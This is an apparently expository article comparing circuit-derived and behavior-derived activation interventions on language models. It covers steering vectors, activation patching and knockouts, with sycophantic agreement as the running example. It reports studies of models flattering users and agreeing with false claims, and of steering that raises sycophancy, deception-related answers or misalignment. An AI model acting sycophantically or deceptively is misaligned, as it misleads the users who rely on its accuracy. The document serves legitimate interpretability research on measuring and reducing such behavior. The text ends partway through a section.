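# Circuit-Derived and Behavior-Derived Interventions on Language Model Dispositions

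## Two ways to change a model's disposition from the inside

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text, one piece at a time. Its dispositions are behavioral tendencies that hold across many inputs, such as agreeing with mistaken users or writing insecure code. Developers usually shape dispositions through training, which changes the model's stored weights, or through written instructions. They can also change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, without altering the weights or instructions.

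Developers can change a model's disposition from the inside in two main ways. For a behavior-derived intervention, a developer collects inputs or responses that show the behavior and others that don't, records the model's activations for each set, and computes the change from the difference. A circuit-derived intervention is based on a circuit, a set of parts and connections that together produce a given behavior. The developer alters parts of the network one at a time to find the ones that produce the behavior, then acts on those parts or reuses their outputs. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) calls the first approach "top-down" and the second "bottom-up". Most methods in use combine elements of both.

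### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a series of layers. GPT-J, a small model from 2021, has 28 layers, and the largest Llama 2 model has 80.

Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write one step of this process as

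$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, each $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of one attention head, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between tokens, for example from a name early in a sentence to the point where the model has to repeat it. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, or 448 in all. The MLP works on each token separately and consists of neurons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe a neuron as a pair of weight vectors: one sets which pattern in the stream activates the neuron, and the other is what the neuron then adds.

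Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units to work with. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, ideally corresponds to one recognizable concept. "Component" here means any head, neuron or feature that a developer can change separately.

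Because the residual stream is a sum, a developer can easily edit it in two ways. The first is to add a vector, which later layers process just as if an earlier head had written it. The second is to set one component's output to zero, called a component knockout, which removes that component's term from the sum. Both edits last only as long as the developer keeps applying them. Researchers use a third operation, activation patching, mainly for experiments. They replace a component's activation with its value on a different input. They then use the resulting change in the output, called the component's indirect effect, to measure how much the component matters causally.

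### Sycophancy, and why a tendency is hard to change

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophantic agreement as a tendency to overly affirm a user's stated beliefs, often at the expense of accuracy. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), a user writes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model agrees, though it would otherwise have answered 6. That paper analyzes only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that errors caused by ignorance don't count as sycophancy.

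The behavior is widespread in current models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) surveyed 102 models from 17 companies and found that every one gave more reasons for the user's initial leaning than against it. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user kept up the pressure over five messages. Failure rates ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The team had favored scenarios in which one of the eight, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed, so these rates probably overstate how often ordinary users encounter the problem.

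To change a single answer, a developer only has to shift the probabilities of a few words after one known prompt, and many crude methods can do that. But a disposition spans many prompts, and the same tendency can come from different parts of the model depending on how the user applies pressure. Chen and colleagues used patching to rank the attention heads that carry a user's wrong opinion in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They then repeated the ranking with free-form questions, with the opinion arriving in a second message, and with the user describing the wrong answer instead of naming it. Each time, eight of the top ten heads were the same. When the user proposed no answer and only asked "Are you sure?", four of the ten matched. Several of the new heads seemed to suppress the model's original correct answer, whereas the earlier set had carried the user's wrong one. A developer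 could reasonably expect disabling the first set to have much less effect when the user only asks "Are you sure?"

Vennemeyer and colleagues found that sycophantic praise ("You are brilliant") lies along a direction in the residual stream nearly perpendicular to the one for sycophantic agreement, and that they could change either with little effect on the other. An intervention that reduces agreement may therefore leave the flattery in place. Measuring sycophancy also takes care. In the Pulipaka and colleagues conversations, 94% of the cited sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply, so a test of single replies would miss them. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy shifts substantially when the user's input is phrased as a question instead of an assertion.

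The intervention has to change how the model responds when the user is wrong, without affecting its other behavior. The developer still wants the model to agree with users when they are right, which is often, and a model that automatically contradicts them is no more accurate than one that gives in.

### Four choices

Every intervention on activations involves four choices: where to act, in which direction, how strongly, and on which inputs. For a steering vector, a fixed vector that a developer adds to the activations, the first three fit in one line:

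$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The site $h$ might be the residual stream at one layer or the output of a single head, at one token or at all of them. The direction is $v$, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A knockout requires fewer choices because it only removes the component's output.

The site and direction of an intervention can be chosen separately, which matters for comparing the two routes. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, treat "where to steer" and "how to steer" as separate questions, and try each way of choosing attention heads with each way of changing them. They also varied the steering strength and the share of heads steered. Success rose with both up to a point that depended on the task, then leveled off, then fell.

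Which inputs to intervene on gets less attention. The simplest policy is to apply the same vector to every input, including conversations in which the user is correct. A developer could instead apply it only when a detector fires, or make the change itself depend on the input. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) does the latter for models that answer questions about left and right in images. The method measures how far an attention head's output departs from its average along the chosen direction and amplifies that departure, so the same rule can push toward "left" on one image and "right" on another.

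With this many settings, some combination will look good on almost any test by luck. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) guards against this by fixing the direction, layer, token position and strength before evaluating any of the answer formats in its test. This precaution takes little effort, and results obtained without it are somewhat less trustworthy.

### A range between two ends

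At one end of the range is the difference-in-means vector. Vennemeyer and colleagues average the residual stream over responses that show sycophantic agreement, subtract the average over responses that don't, and add the result back at a chosen layer. No causal test enters into building it. (They do test the finished vector, by checking whether adding it changes what the model says.)

With function vectors, by contrast, a causal test selects the components and so determines the vector's content. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J lists of word pairs that demonstrated a task, such as producing antonyms, and then scrambled lists that demonstrated no task. They patched each head's average output from the intact lists into the scrambled ones and found the ten heads that did most to restore correct answers. The function vector is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs. It is still added to the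 residual stream, about a third of the way through the network.

A lot of work falls between circuit-derived and behavior-derived interventions. Inference-time intervention (2023) trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as truthfulness from activations, on every attention head. It then steers the heads with the most accurate probes. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) likewise uses probes to find heads linked to sycophancy, and steering those heads reduced it. Probes narrow down where to intervene, but they show only that a head contains information, which the model may not use. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues instead choose heads by indirect effect, a causal measure, but their most successful direction is still a difference in means. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) also picks its 22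 heads by a causal ranking, then adds or subtracts the difference between two conditions' averages.

| Intervention | Basis for the site | Source of the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector (Vennemeyer and colleagues) | A layer of the residual stream, with no causal test | Responses with the behavior minus responses without it |
| Inference-time intervention | Heads with the most accurate probes | Difference in means at those heads |
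| Generative causal mediation (Sankaranarayanan and colleagues) | Heads with the largest indirect effects | Usually a difference in means at those heads |
| Function vector (Todd and colleagues) | One layer of the residual stream | Summed average outputs of heads with the largest indirect effects |
| Removal of opinion heads (Chen and colleagues) | Heads with large effects under patching | None, since the edit removes the heads' output |

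Methods all along this range use contrasting examples. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) notes that almost all steering methods need them, either to find the components or to estimate the vector. The routes differ in whether researchers run an experiment on the model's internals between collecting the examples and intervening, and in which of the four choices that experiment determines.

### The case for each route

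The argument for working from behavior is that it is what the developer wants to change. The examples define the target, and the developer judges the vector by whether the model's responses move toward it. The developer doesn't have to understand how sycophancy works first, and the method doesn't depend on the behavior having only a few causes. It may have many. When Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on two other small models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the user's opinion was spread over a broader set of heads than in Llama.

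This worked well for Vennemeyer and colleagues. Adding their agreement vector to Qwen3-30B sharply raised sycophantic agreement while barely changing praise or agreement with correct users. Developers normally want to reduce sycophancy, though, and the main experiment increased it. The team had filtered the questions so strictly that there was almost no sycophancy left to remove.

This route may pick up things that merely accompany the behavior, because a difference between two sets of examples contains everything that differs between them. Causal experiments can sort these out, as in Chen and colleagues' work. They patched activations from a plain question into the same question with a false opinion attached. As a control, they also patched them into a version with no opinion, in which the correct answer had moved to a different letter. Heads from layer 17 onward mattered in both cases,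 so they probably help retrieve answers in general. Certain earlier heads mattered only when there was an opinion. Removing a small set of those early heads eliminated most of the sycophantic agreement and reduced accuracy on plain questions only slightly.

The argument is that an intervention that acts on the cause should keep working wherever that cause operates, and there is some evidence for this. Todd and colleagues took their antonym vector from lists of word pairs and added it while GPT-J completed ordinary sentences. On the prompt 'The word "x", means', the share of completions containing the right antonym rose from 1.5% to 55.2%.

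But the cause that a test identifies is partly specific to the prompts used to find it. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, and the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. In one test on the word "salty", the antonym vector from open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket. The heads that encoded a concept the same way across formats were largely different from the heads used for the function vectors. A vector built from them transferred more consistently, though with smaller gains. A causal test on one kind of prompt is therefore weak evidence about another, though I would not call this a refutation of the causal route.

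Drug discovery has a similar divide. In phenotypic screening, researchers test many compounds for a wanted effect on cells or organisms without first choosing a molecular target. In target-based discovery, they choose a molecule that they believe drives the disease and look for compounds that act on it. Behavior-derived interventions resemble phenotypic screening, and circuit-derived interventions resemble target-based discovery. Component knockouts resemble gene knockouts, which disable a gene to learn what it does. The comparison is useful mainly because biologists have longer experience with these mistakes. It is loose because nobody can read and reset everything in a cell the way a developer can read and reset every activation in a model.

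### What counts as dependable

A dependable intervention still works on new inputs, has few off-target effects (changes to anything other than the behavior it was meant to alter), and fails only under conditions the developer knows about.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues could reach success rates of at least 80% while steering no more than 5% of heads on the prompts they had used to build their interventions, with one exception among their tasks and models. On a separate set of sycophancy prompts, the rate was between 10% and 30%. The original sycophancy prompts were so easy that steering a random 3% of heads could succeed every time, which suggests that success on them is very weak evidence for the method.

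The clearest example of off-target effects from reducing sycophancy comes from a written instruction, though the same problem arises with interventions on activations. When Pulipaka and colleagues told models to prioritize accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures fell from 64% to 7%. But its failures to respond properly to what users had said about their feelings and circumstances rose from 5.5% to 42%, which measuring only sycophancy would have missed.

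An intervention can work well on average and still fail under some conditions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a steering vector helped on some inputs, did nothing on others, and pushed the model the wrong way on still others. A developer can accept an intervention that is known to be weak against "Are you sure?" by testing for that case and adding a second measure. A vector that makes an unknown fraction of conversations more sycophantic is much harder to justify, even if it reduces sycophancy on average.

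## Building a steering vector from contrasting examples

Behavior-derived interventions usually start from contrast pairs, which are matched inputs or responses that differ, as far as possible, only in the target behavior. Computing a vector from these pairs is easy, but it is much harder to choose good pairs and to test whether the vector has the intended effect.

### From pairs to a steering step

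*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) takes its sycophancy pairs from the datasets of Vennemeyer and colleagues. In one pair, a user claims to be a geography professor and says that Bishkek is in Germany. One reply agrees, and the other says Bishkek is in Kyrgyzstan. Everything before the reply is identical, so it cancels when the developer subtracts.

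Estimates of how many pairs a developer needs vary. *Representation Engineering* (2023) suggests that 5 to 128 examples are typically enough. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured how quickly the vector stabilizes as pairs are added. For each of 36 behaviors, Braun built vectors from random subsets of pairs and compared them with a vector built from 500 pairs, using cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. With 150 pairs, the similarity exceeded 0.95 for most behaviors.

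The developer also has to decide which layer's activations to keep, and at which tokens. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used multiple-choice questions and kept only the activation at the answer letter. Other researchers read the last token of the prompt or average over the whole response. To choose a layer, developers usually try the vector at each one and keep the layer with the largest effect. Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effect at layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one. *Persona Matters* (2026) skips the search and uses a layer about halfway through the model.

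With $N$ pairs, the difference-in-means vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right) = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

where $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the activations for the two halves of pair $i$, with and without the behavior, and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are their averages. Here is an invented example in which each activation has only two numbers:

| Pair | Sycophantic reply | Candid reply | Difference |
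|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (5, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −1) |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (0, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Mean | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | (3, 0) |

Suppose the first number tracks agreement with false claims and the second tracks warmth of tone. (Real activations have thousands of numbers, and few have such a clear meaning.) The pairs also differ in warmth, but in opposite directions, so those differences cancel in the average, which gives $v = (3, 0)$.

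Suppose the activation in a new conversation is (3.5, 1), and the developer wants less sycophancy. With a steering strength of −1, the steered activation is (3.5, 1) − (3, 0) = (0.5, 1). With a strength of −0.5, it is (2, 1). The developer repeats this subtraction at each token the model generates.

A strength of 1 moves the average candid activation exactly onto the average sycophantic one. Bajwa and Poesio rescale every direction they test so that a strength of 1 always covers this distance. Otherwise, a longer vector would look more effective just because it changes the activations more. Panickssery and colleagues limited their range of strengths because very large ones damage the text.

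The last step is to test the vector on prompts that were not used to build it. Panickssery and colleagues held out 50 questions for each behavior. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or changes) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability, to 0.60. A developer who tested only subtraction would have missed this problem.

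### One pair, many pairs, and whole personas

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which builds a steering vector from only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The method pads the two prompts to the same number of tokens, subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's, and adds the difference to the activations of a new prompt. Turner and colleagues used it to make GPT-2-XL write about weddings. When they added the vector at the best layer, more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it.

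A vector built from a single pair also reflects every peculiarity of its two prompts. Panickssery and colleagues note that activation addition did not work consistently across behaviors and was sensitive to the choice of prompts. Their method, contrastive activation addition, averages over hundreds of pairs, so these peculiarities tend to cancel. The two halves of each pair contain the same question and differ only in the final answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues then add the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

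*Representation Engineering* replaces the average with the first principal component, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. In the invented example, the three differences all have 3 as their first number and vary only in the second, so their first principal component would point along warmth and miss sycophancy entirely. *Representation Engineering* avoids this problem by flipping the sign of every other difference, which turns the shared shift of 3 into a large spread between 3 and −3 and brings the first principal component close to the sycophancy axis.

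Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a mathematical reason to prefer the plain average. Write $d_i$ for the difference in pair $i$ and $\bar d$ for the average difference. The squared error left after adding a vector $v$ to every activation without the behavior is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert d_i - v\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert d_i - \bar d\rVert^2 + \lVert \bar d - v\rVert^2$$

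The first term on the right does not depend on $v$, and the second is zero when $v = \bar d$, so no other fixed vector brings the activations closer, on average, to their counterparts. This result may not hold for an individual input. It also concerns activations, which matter to a developer only because of the behavior they produce.

Im and Li also compared the methods on seven behaviors in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and the difference in means had the highest accuracy on all seven. On refusal, it reached 90%, compared with 80% for a direction taken from a classifier and 64% for the principal component of the differences. But their formula for the principal component leaves out the sign flips, so the comparison may not be a fair test of the method in *Representation Engineering*.

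In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which spare the developer from writing pairs by hand. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developer supplies a trait's name and a short description. A strong language model then writes opposed system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), one encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it. The target model responds under both. The developer averages the activations over each response's tokens and takes the difference in means as before. *Persona Matters* uses 20 questions per trait, has another model score the responses, and keeps only those rated at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied much the same procedure to 240 traits.

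The examples are now full responses that the model itself wrote, which are closer to ordinary use than an answer of just A or B. They are also less tightly matched, because two free responses can differ in length, content and wording as well as in the trait. The method also requires the model to produce responses that show the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, found that gpt-oss-20b refused to produce any "evil" examples, so they had nothing to average. They instead built the vector in a fine-tuned variant of the model, and it worked when they transferred it to the original.

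Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits in two models, and sycophancy was among those that rose most. Traits that the models already showed strongly, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, barely rose. In Qwen3-8B, the strongest steering raised the nine such traits by an average of 3.8 points out of 100, compared with 21.4 for general personality traits. Some of that gap is a ceiling effect, since a trait that already scores above 70 has little room to rise. The experiments only pushed traits upward, so they did not test how easily steering can reduce sycophancy.

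### Detecting a behavior and changing it

A steering vector can also serve as a probe. The developer multiplies each number in an activation by the matching number in the vector and adds the products. In the invented example, the average sycophantic reply scores 4 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 12, and the average candid reply scores 3. The new conversation scores 10.5, so the probe would flag it as probably sycophantic.

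In October 2026, Bajwa and Poesio tested whether the direction that best detects a behavior also changes it best. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and studied deception, sycophancy, and awareness that a situation is high-stakes. They computed directions using either the difference in means or logistic regression, a standard classifier that looks for the direction that best separates two sets of examples. To combine the tokens of each example, they took only the last token, averaged them all, or learned a weight for each. They learned weights only with logistic regression, and they did not steer with the last-token directions.

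They scored detection by the chance that a probe ranks a random example with the behavior above a random example without it, so guessing scores 0.5. To score steering, they added the vector while the model processed a transcript that lacked the behavior, then asked the model whether the behavior was present. A score of 0 means the model's answer did not change, and 1 means it matched the usual answer for transcripts with the behavior. The table lists the direction that scored best at each task on data unlike the training examples, along with the layers they selected.

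| Behavior | Best for detecting | Best for steering | Layer for detecting | Layers for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, average of tokens (0.72) | Difference in means, average of tokens | 12 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | Logistic regression, average of tokens (0.77) | Difference in means, average of tokens | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | Difference in means, last token (0.88) | Logistic regression, learned weights | 19 | 6–10 |

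For deception and high stakes, the difference in means steered better than the classifier, sometimes by a wide margin, although the classifier was better at detection. On high-stakes conversations at a strength of 2, the difference in means scored 1.34, while logistic regression scored 0.68 with learned weights and 0.32 with averaged tokens. Earlier work on truthfulness, including inference-time intervention, found the same pattern. The reason may be that a classifier can rely on information that the model does not use.

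The pattern reversed for sycophancy, but there are good reasons not to give this result much weight. The replies follow a template and usually differ only near the end, where the model names Germany or Kyrgyzstan. Averaging over all the tokens dilutes that difference, while the learned weights concentrate on the word that differs. The last-token difference in means, which detected sycophancy best, might have steered well too, but nobody tested it.

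The reversal also depends on how steering is measured. Bajwa and Poesio had a second model rate the steered model's replies from 1 to 10. On unfamiliar math questions, the difference in means at a strength of 1 raised judged sycophancy from about 1 to 9.4. The other two directions hardly changed it. At the same strength, the difference in means had moved the question-based score in the wrong direction, to −0.92. Judged by what the model writes, the difference in means was therefore still the strongest direction for sycophancy, although coherence dropped to 4.2 out of 10. Each rating is an average over only 24 replies, and no one checked the judge against human raters.

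For deception and high stakes, steering on unfamiliar data changed the model's answers about a transcript but barely changed the replies it wrote. So a vector can shift how a model describes a behavior without producing much of that behavior.

Detection and steering also worked best at different layers. For sycophancy and high stakes, detection was best nine or ten layers after the end of the best range for steering. This may be because a behavior is easiest to detect once the model has largely computed its response, when fewer layers remain to act on a change. Whatever the reason, a developer who steers at the layer with the most accurate probe may be steering too late.

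### When pairs differ in more than the behavior

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates formality by pairing a request to draft a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about how the quarter went. The requests also differ in recipient, medium and probably length, so a vector built from many pairs like this would mix those differences with formality.

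In the invented example, suppose that every sycophantic reply had also been warmer, adding 2 to its second number. The sycophantic average would then be (4, 4) and the vector would be (3, 2). Subtracting it from (3.5, 1) gives (0.5, −1). Sycophancy falls by as much as before, but the model's replies also become cold. More pairs of the same kind would not help, because they would all have the same error.

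*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) created this problem on purpose, using ten concepts and two training sets of equal size. One set had a natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the examples in the other came from a single cluster of topics. The steering score of one method based on averages fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed set. The vector from the skewed set mostly represented the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.849 to the topic direction.

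If the developer knows the unwanted direction, the repair is simple. Let $u$ be that direction, scaled to length 1. Then

$$v' = v - u\,(u^\top v)$$

removes the part of $v$ that lies along $u$. In the invented example, $u = (0, 1)$ and (3, 2) becomes (3, 0) again. In the topic experiment, this repair brought the score to 0.583. The paper's own method, which estimates the unwanted variation without topic labels, reached 0.543. These are encouraging numbers, though the experiment contained one large confound that the researchers had put there themselves. A developer with an ordinary dataset may not know what to look for.

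Sometimes the answer itself is the confound. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers models that judge whether one statement contradicts another or follows from it. When the right answer is "contradiction", a model succeeds by giving that label and almost always fails by giving "entailment". Successes and failures then differ mainly in which of the two words the model gives, so a vector built from that difference may only push the model toward one of them. Possible remedies include balancing the labels among successes and failures, removing the directions that produce the label words, and swapping labels in some examples.

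Balancing the examples can keep the answer letter out of the vector, but the vector's effect may still depend on the letter in the prompt. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomized whether A or B stood for the target behavior, so the letter should have canceled out of the average. Their vectors still worked better when the target answer had a particular letter, which was B for one corrigibility dataset and A for one self-awareness dataset. In some datasets, the letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained a large part of the variation in the vector's effect between inputs.

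For sycophancy, the obvious confound is agreement. If every non-sycophantic reply contradicts the user, the vector will contain agreement in general, and subtracting it could make the model contradict people who are right. The data Bajwa and Poesio used partly guards against this, because the assistant agrees with a correct user in 29% of the non-sycophantic examples. But they did not check whether their probes could distinguish honest agreement from sycophantic agreement, so the detection score of 0.88 may partly reflect replies that repeat the user's words.

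### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer letters, yet in several of their 40 datasets steering still pushed almost half of the inputs away from the target behavior. To find out why, Braun examined 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat, building each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 other prompts. Braun measured the model's score for the answer that shows the behavior minus its score for the answer that does not. Adding the vector should increase this difference, but it decreased it for about a third of all inputs.

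The share of inputs that shifted in the wrong direction ranged from 3% for some behaviors to 50% for others. Among the six behaviors that steered best, it averaged between 9.5% and 22.5%, depending on how Braun had written the training prompts. Among the six that steered worst, it was about half, so choosing at random whether to add or subtract the vector would work about as well. A shift in the wrong direction doesn't necessarily change the model's answer, since the option it shifts away from may still have the higher score. But the average shift hides a large group of inputs on which the vector is counterproductive.

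Braun found two properties of the training activations that partly predict which behaviors will steer well. The first is how closely the differences from individual pairs align with the final vector. If one pair gives (3, 0) and another gives (−2, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is shorter than either and points partly away from the second. Braun's data showed the same cancellation. The individual differences were typically about twice as long as the final vector for the behaviors that steered best, and more than four times as long for those that steered worst.

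The second property is how well the two sets of activations separate along the vector. Braun measures this with the discriminability index,

$$d' = \frac{|m^+ - m^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

where $m^+$ and $m^-$ are the average positions of the two sets along the vector and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are their variances. A high value means that the gap between the sets is large compared with the spread inside each one. Both properties correlated significantly with the size of the steering effect and with the share of inputs that moved the wrong way. They rank behaviors, however, and do not tell the developer which particular inputs will go wrong.

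When steering worked badly for a behavior, the two sets often overlapped along the difference in means, but logistic regression could still find a direction that separated them almost completely. An accurate probe is therefore weak evidence that a behavior will be easy to steer.

Changing the prompt format did not solve the problem either. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven formats for the training examples, some with written instructions or demonstrations of the behavior. Vectors for the same behavior in different formats had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, so some were nearly perpendicular. Yet no format steered consistently better than the rest, and a behavior that was hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the others. Some formats with instructions gave a stable vector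 from only ten pairs, but those vectors steered no more reliably. Braun and colleagues conclude that some behaviors do not correspond to a single direction in the model, in which case no fixed vector will suit every input. They caution that their experiments cover one model and only multiple-choice questions.

A developer can calculate both measures from the saved activations before steering anything. As a related check, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) recomputes the differences for individual pairs and flags a behavior when their average direction matches the stored vector poorly. Low agreement is a good reason to expect problems, but pairs that all share a confound will also agree with one another, so high agreement is less informative.

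## Building an intervention from causal components

Averaging over contrast pairs shows what changes along with a behavior, but not which parts of the model produce it. To find those parts, a developer has to alter them and measure the effect. Developers usually choose a metric for the behavior, replace each component's activation in turn, and rank the components by how much the metric changes. They then test the highest-ranked components as a group and build an intervention from them.

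### Scoring one component at a time

Much of the work on circuits measures how a model predicts a single word. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) start a sentence with "The teacher" or "The teachers" and take the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Sycophancy rarely shows in a single word, so Sankaranarayanan and colleagues score whole responses. In their sycophancy task, a user shows the model a haiku, says either "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku", and asks for a critique. They save both responses, and the model tends to praise the poem in the first case and criticize it in the second.

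They then run the model on the "love" prompt, but give one attention head the output it had on the "hate" prompt. If that head carries the user's opinion, the critical response should become more likely relative to the praise. Write $x$ for the original prompt, $r_o$ for the original response, $r_c$ for the contrasting response, and $z_c$ for the output of head $Z$ on the contrasting prompt. The indirect effect of the head is

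$$\mathrm{IE}(Z) = \Big[\log p(r_c \mid x, Z \leftarrow z_c) - \log p(r_o \mid x, Z \leftarrow z_c)\Big] - \Big[\log p(r_c \mid x) - \log p(r_o \mid x)\Big]$$

The first bracket comes from the patched run and the second from the unpatched run. The second bracket is the same for every head, so subtracting it doesn't change how the heads rank on a given pair, but it makes a score of zero mean no effect. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the developer can compute the score from two fixed texts, without generating new responses or paying anyone to judge them.

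Here is an example with three heads and invented numbers:

| Run | Log probability of criticism | Log probability of praise | Difference | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | −60 | −50 | −10 | |
| Head A patched | −55 | −51 | −4 | 6 |
| Head B patched | −57 | −52 | −5 | 5 |
| Head C patched | −56 | −46 | −10 | 0 |

Without a patch, the model is about 22,000 times as likely to write this praise as this criticism ($e^{10}$). Patching head A cuts that ratio to about 55 ($e^4$), so praise is still more likely. Patching head C makes both responses more likely by the same factor, so its indirect effect is zero. A developer who looked only at the probability of the criticism would have ranked head C second, ahead of head B.

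In practice, the developer averages each head's score over many pairs. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used 50 for each task.

The ranking depends on the measure, and the haiku task shows how a reasonable measure can miss the disposition. The critical response is sycophantic too, because the model criticizes the poem to match a user who hates it. A head with a high score probably carries the user's opinion, whether the user likes or hates the poem. Giving that head its "hate" value makes the model harsher but doesn't make its critique more independent of the user. Chen and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by patching in activations from a question with no opinion attached.

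### What to put in a component's place

The replacement value determines which question the experiment answers. There are three common choices:

| Replacement | Question |
|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Its mean over many inputs | Does it matter how the component responds to this input in particular? |
| Its value on a contrasting input | Does the component carry the difference between these two inputs? |

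The simplest way to knock out a component is to set its output to zero, which requires no second prompt. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a component's neutral state. If a head always adds roughly the same large vector, later layers may depend on that vector, and removing it could damage the output even if the head has nothing to do with the behavior. Conversely, knocking out a component that contributes to the behavior can have little effect if other components compensate.

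Replacing the activation with a mean avoids some of this. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing an activation with a mean, or with its value on another input, removes only the information that varies across the chosen set of inputs. Suppose a head's output encodes that the user has supplied a poem. Replacing that output with an average over haiku prompts would leave this information in place, while an average over all kinds of text would remove most of it. So the developer also has to choose which inputs to average over.

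A mean can still be an unnatural value. If a head outputs 3 on half of the inputs and −3 on the other half, its mean is 0, which it never outputs. Values from other inputs don't have this problem, because the model produced them. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls them probably the most principled choice for that reason. Averaging the effects of many such values can give a different result from substituting their mean.

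Using a contrasting input gives the most specific answer, but that answer depends heavily on how well the developer has matched the two inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden. This can find components that distinguish the two people, but not components that respond to any political leader, since both prompts mention one. If the prompts also differed in length or tone, the ranking would include components that handle those differences. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues limit this problem by using prompts that differ at a single token, such as "love" and "hate". That is easy for a haiku, but much harder for a long conversation in which a user's persistence gradually changes the model's behavior.

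### Estimating the effects with gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component. GPT-J has 448 attention heads, so patching all of them on 50 pairs would take 22,400 runs. For a sparse autoencoder with two million features, even one pair would take two million runs.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the measure changes as the activation changes slightly. If $m$ is the measure, $a$ is the component's activation on the original input and $a'$ is its activation on the contrasting one, the estimate is

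$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m \cdot (a' - a)$$

The developer runs the model forward on both inputs and then backward once, which gives the gradients for every component. The 50 pairs now take 100 forward runs and 50 backward runs, however many components there are.

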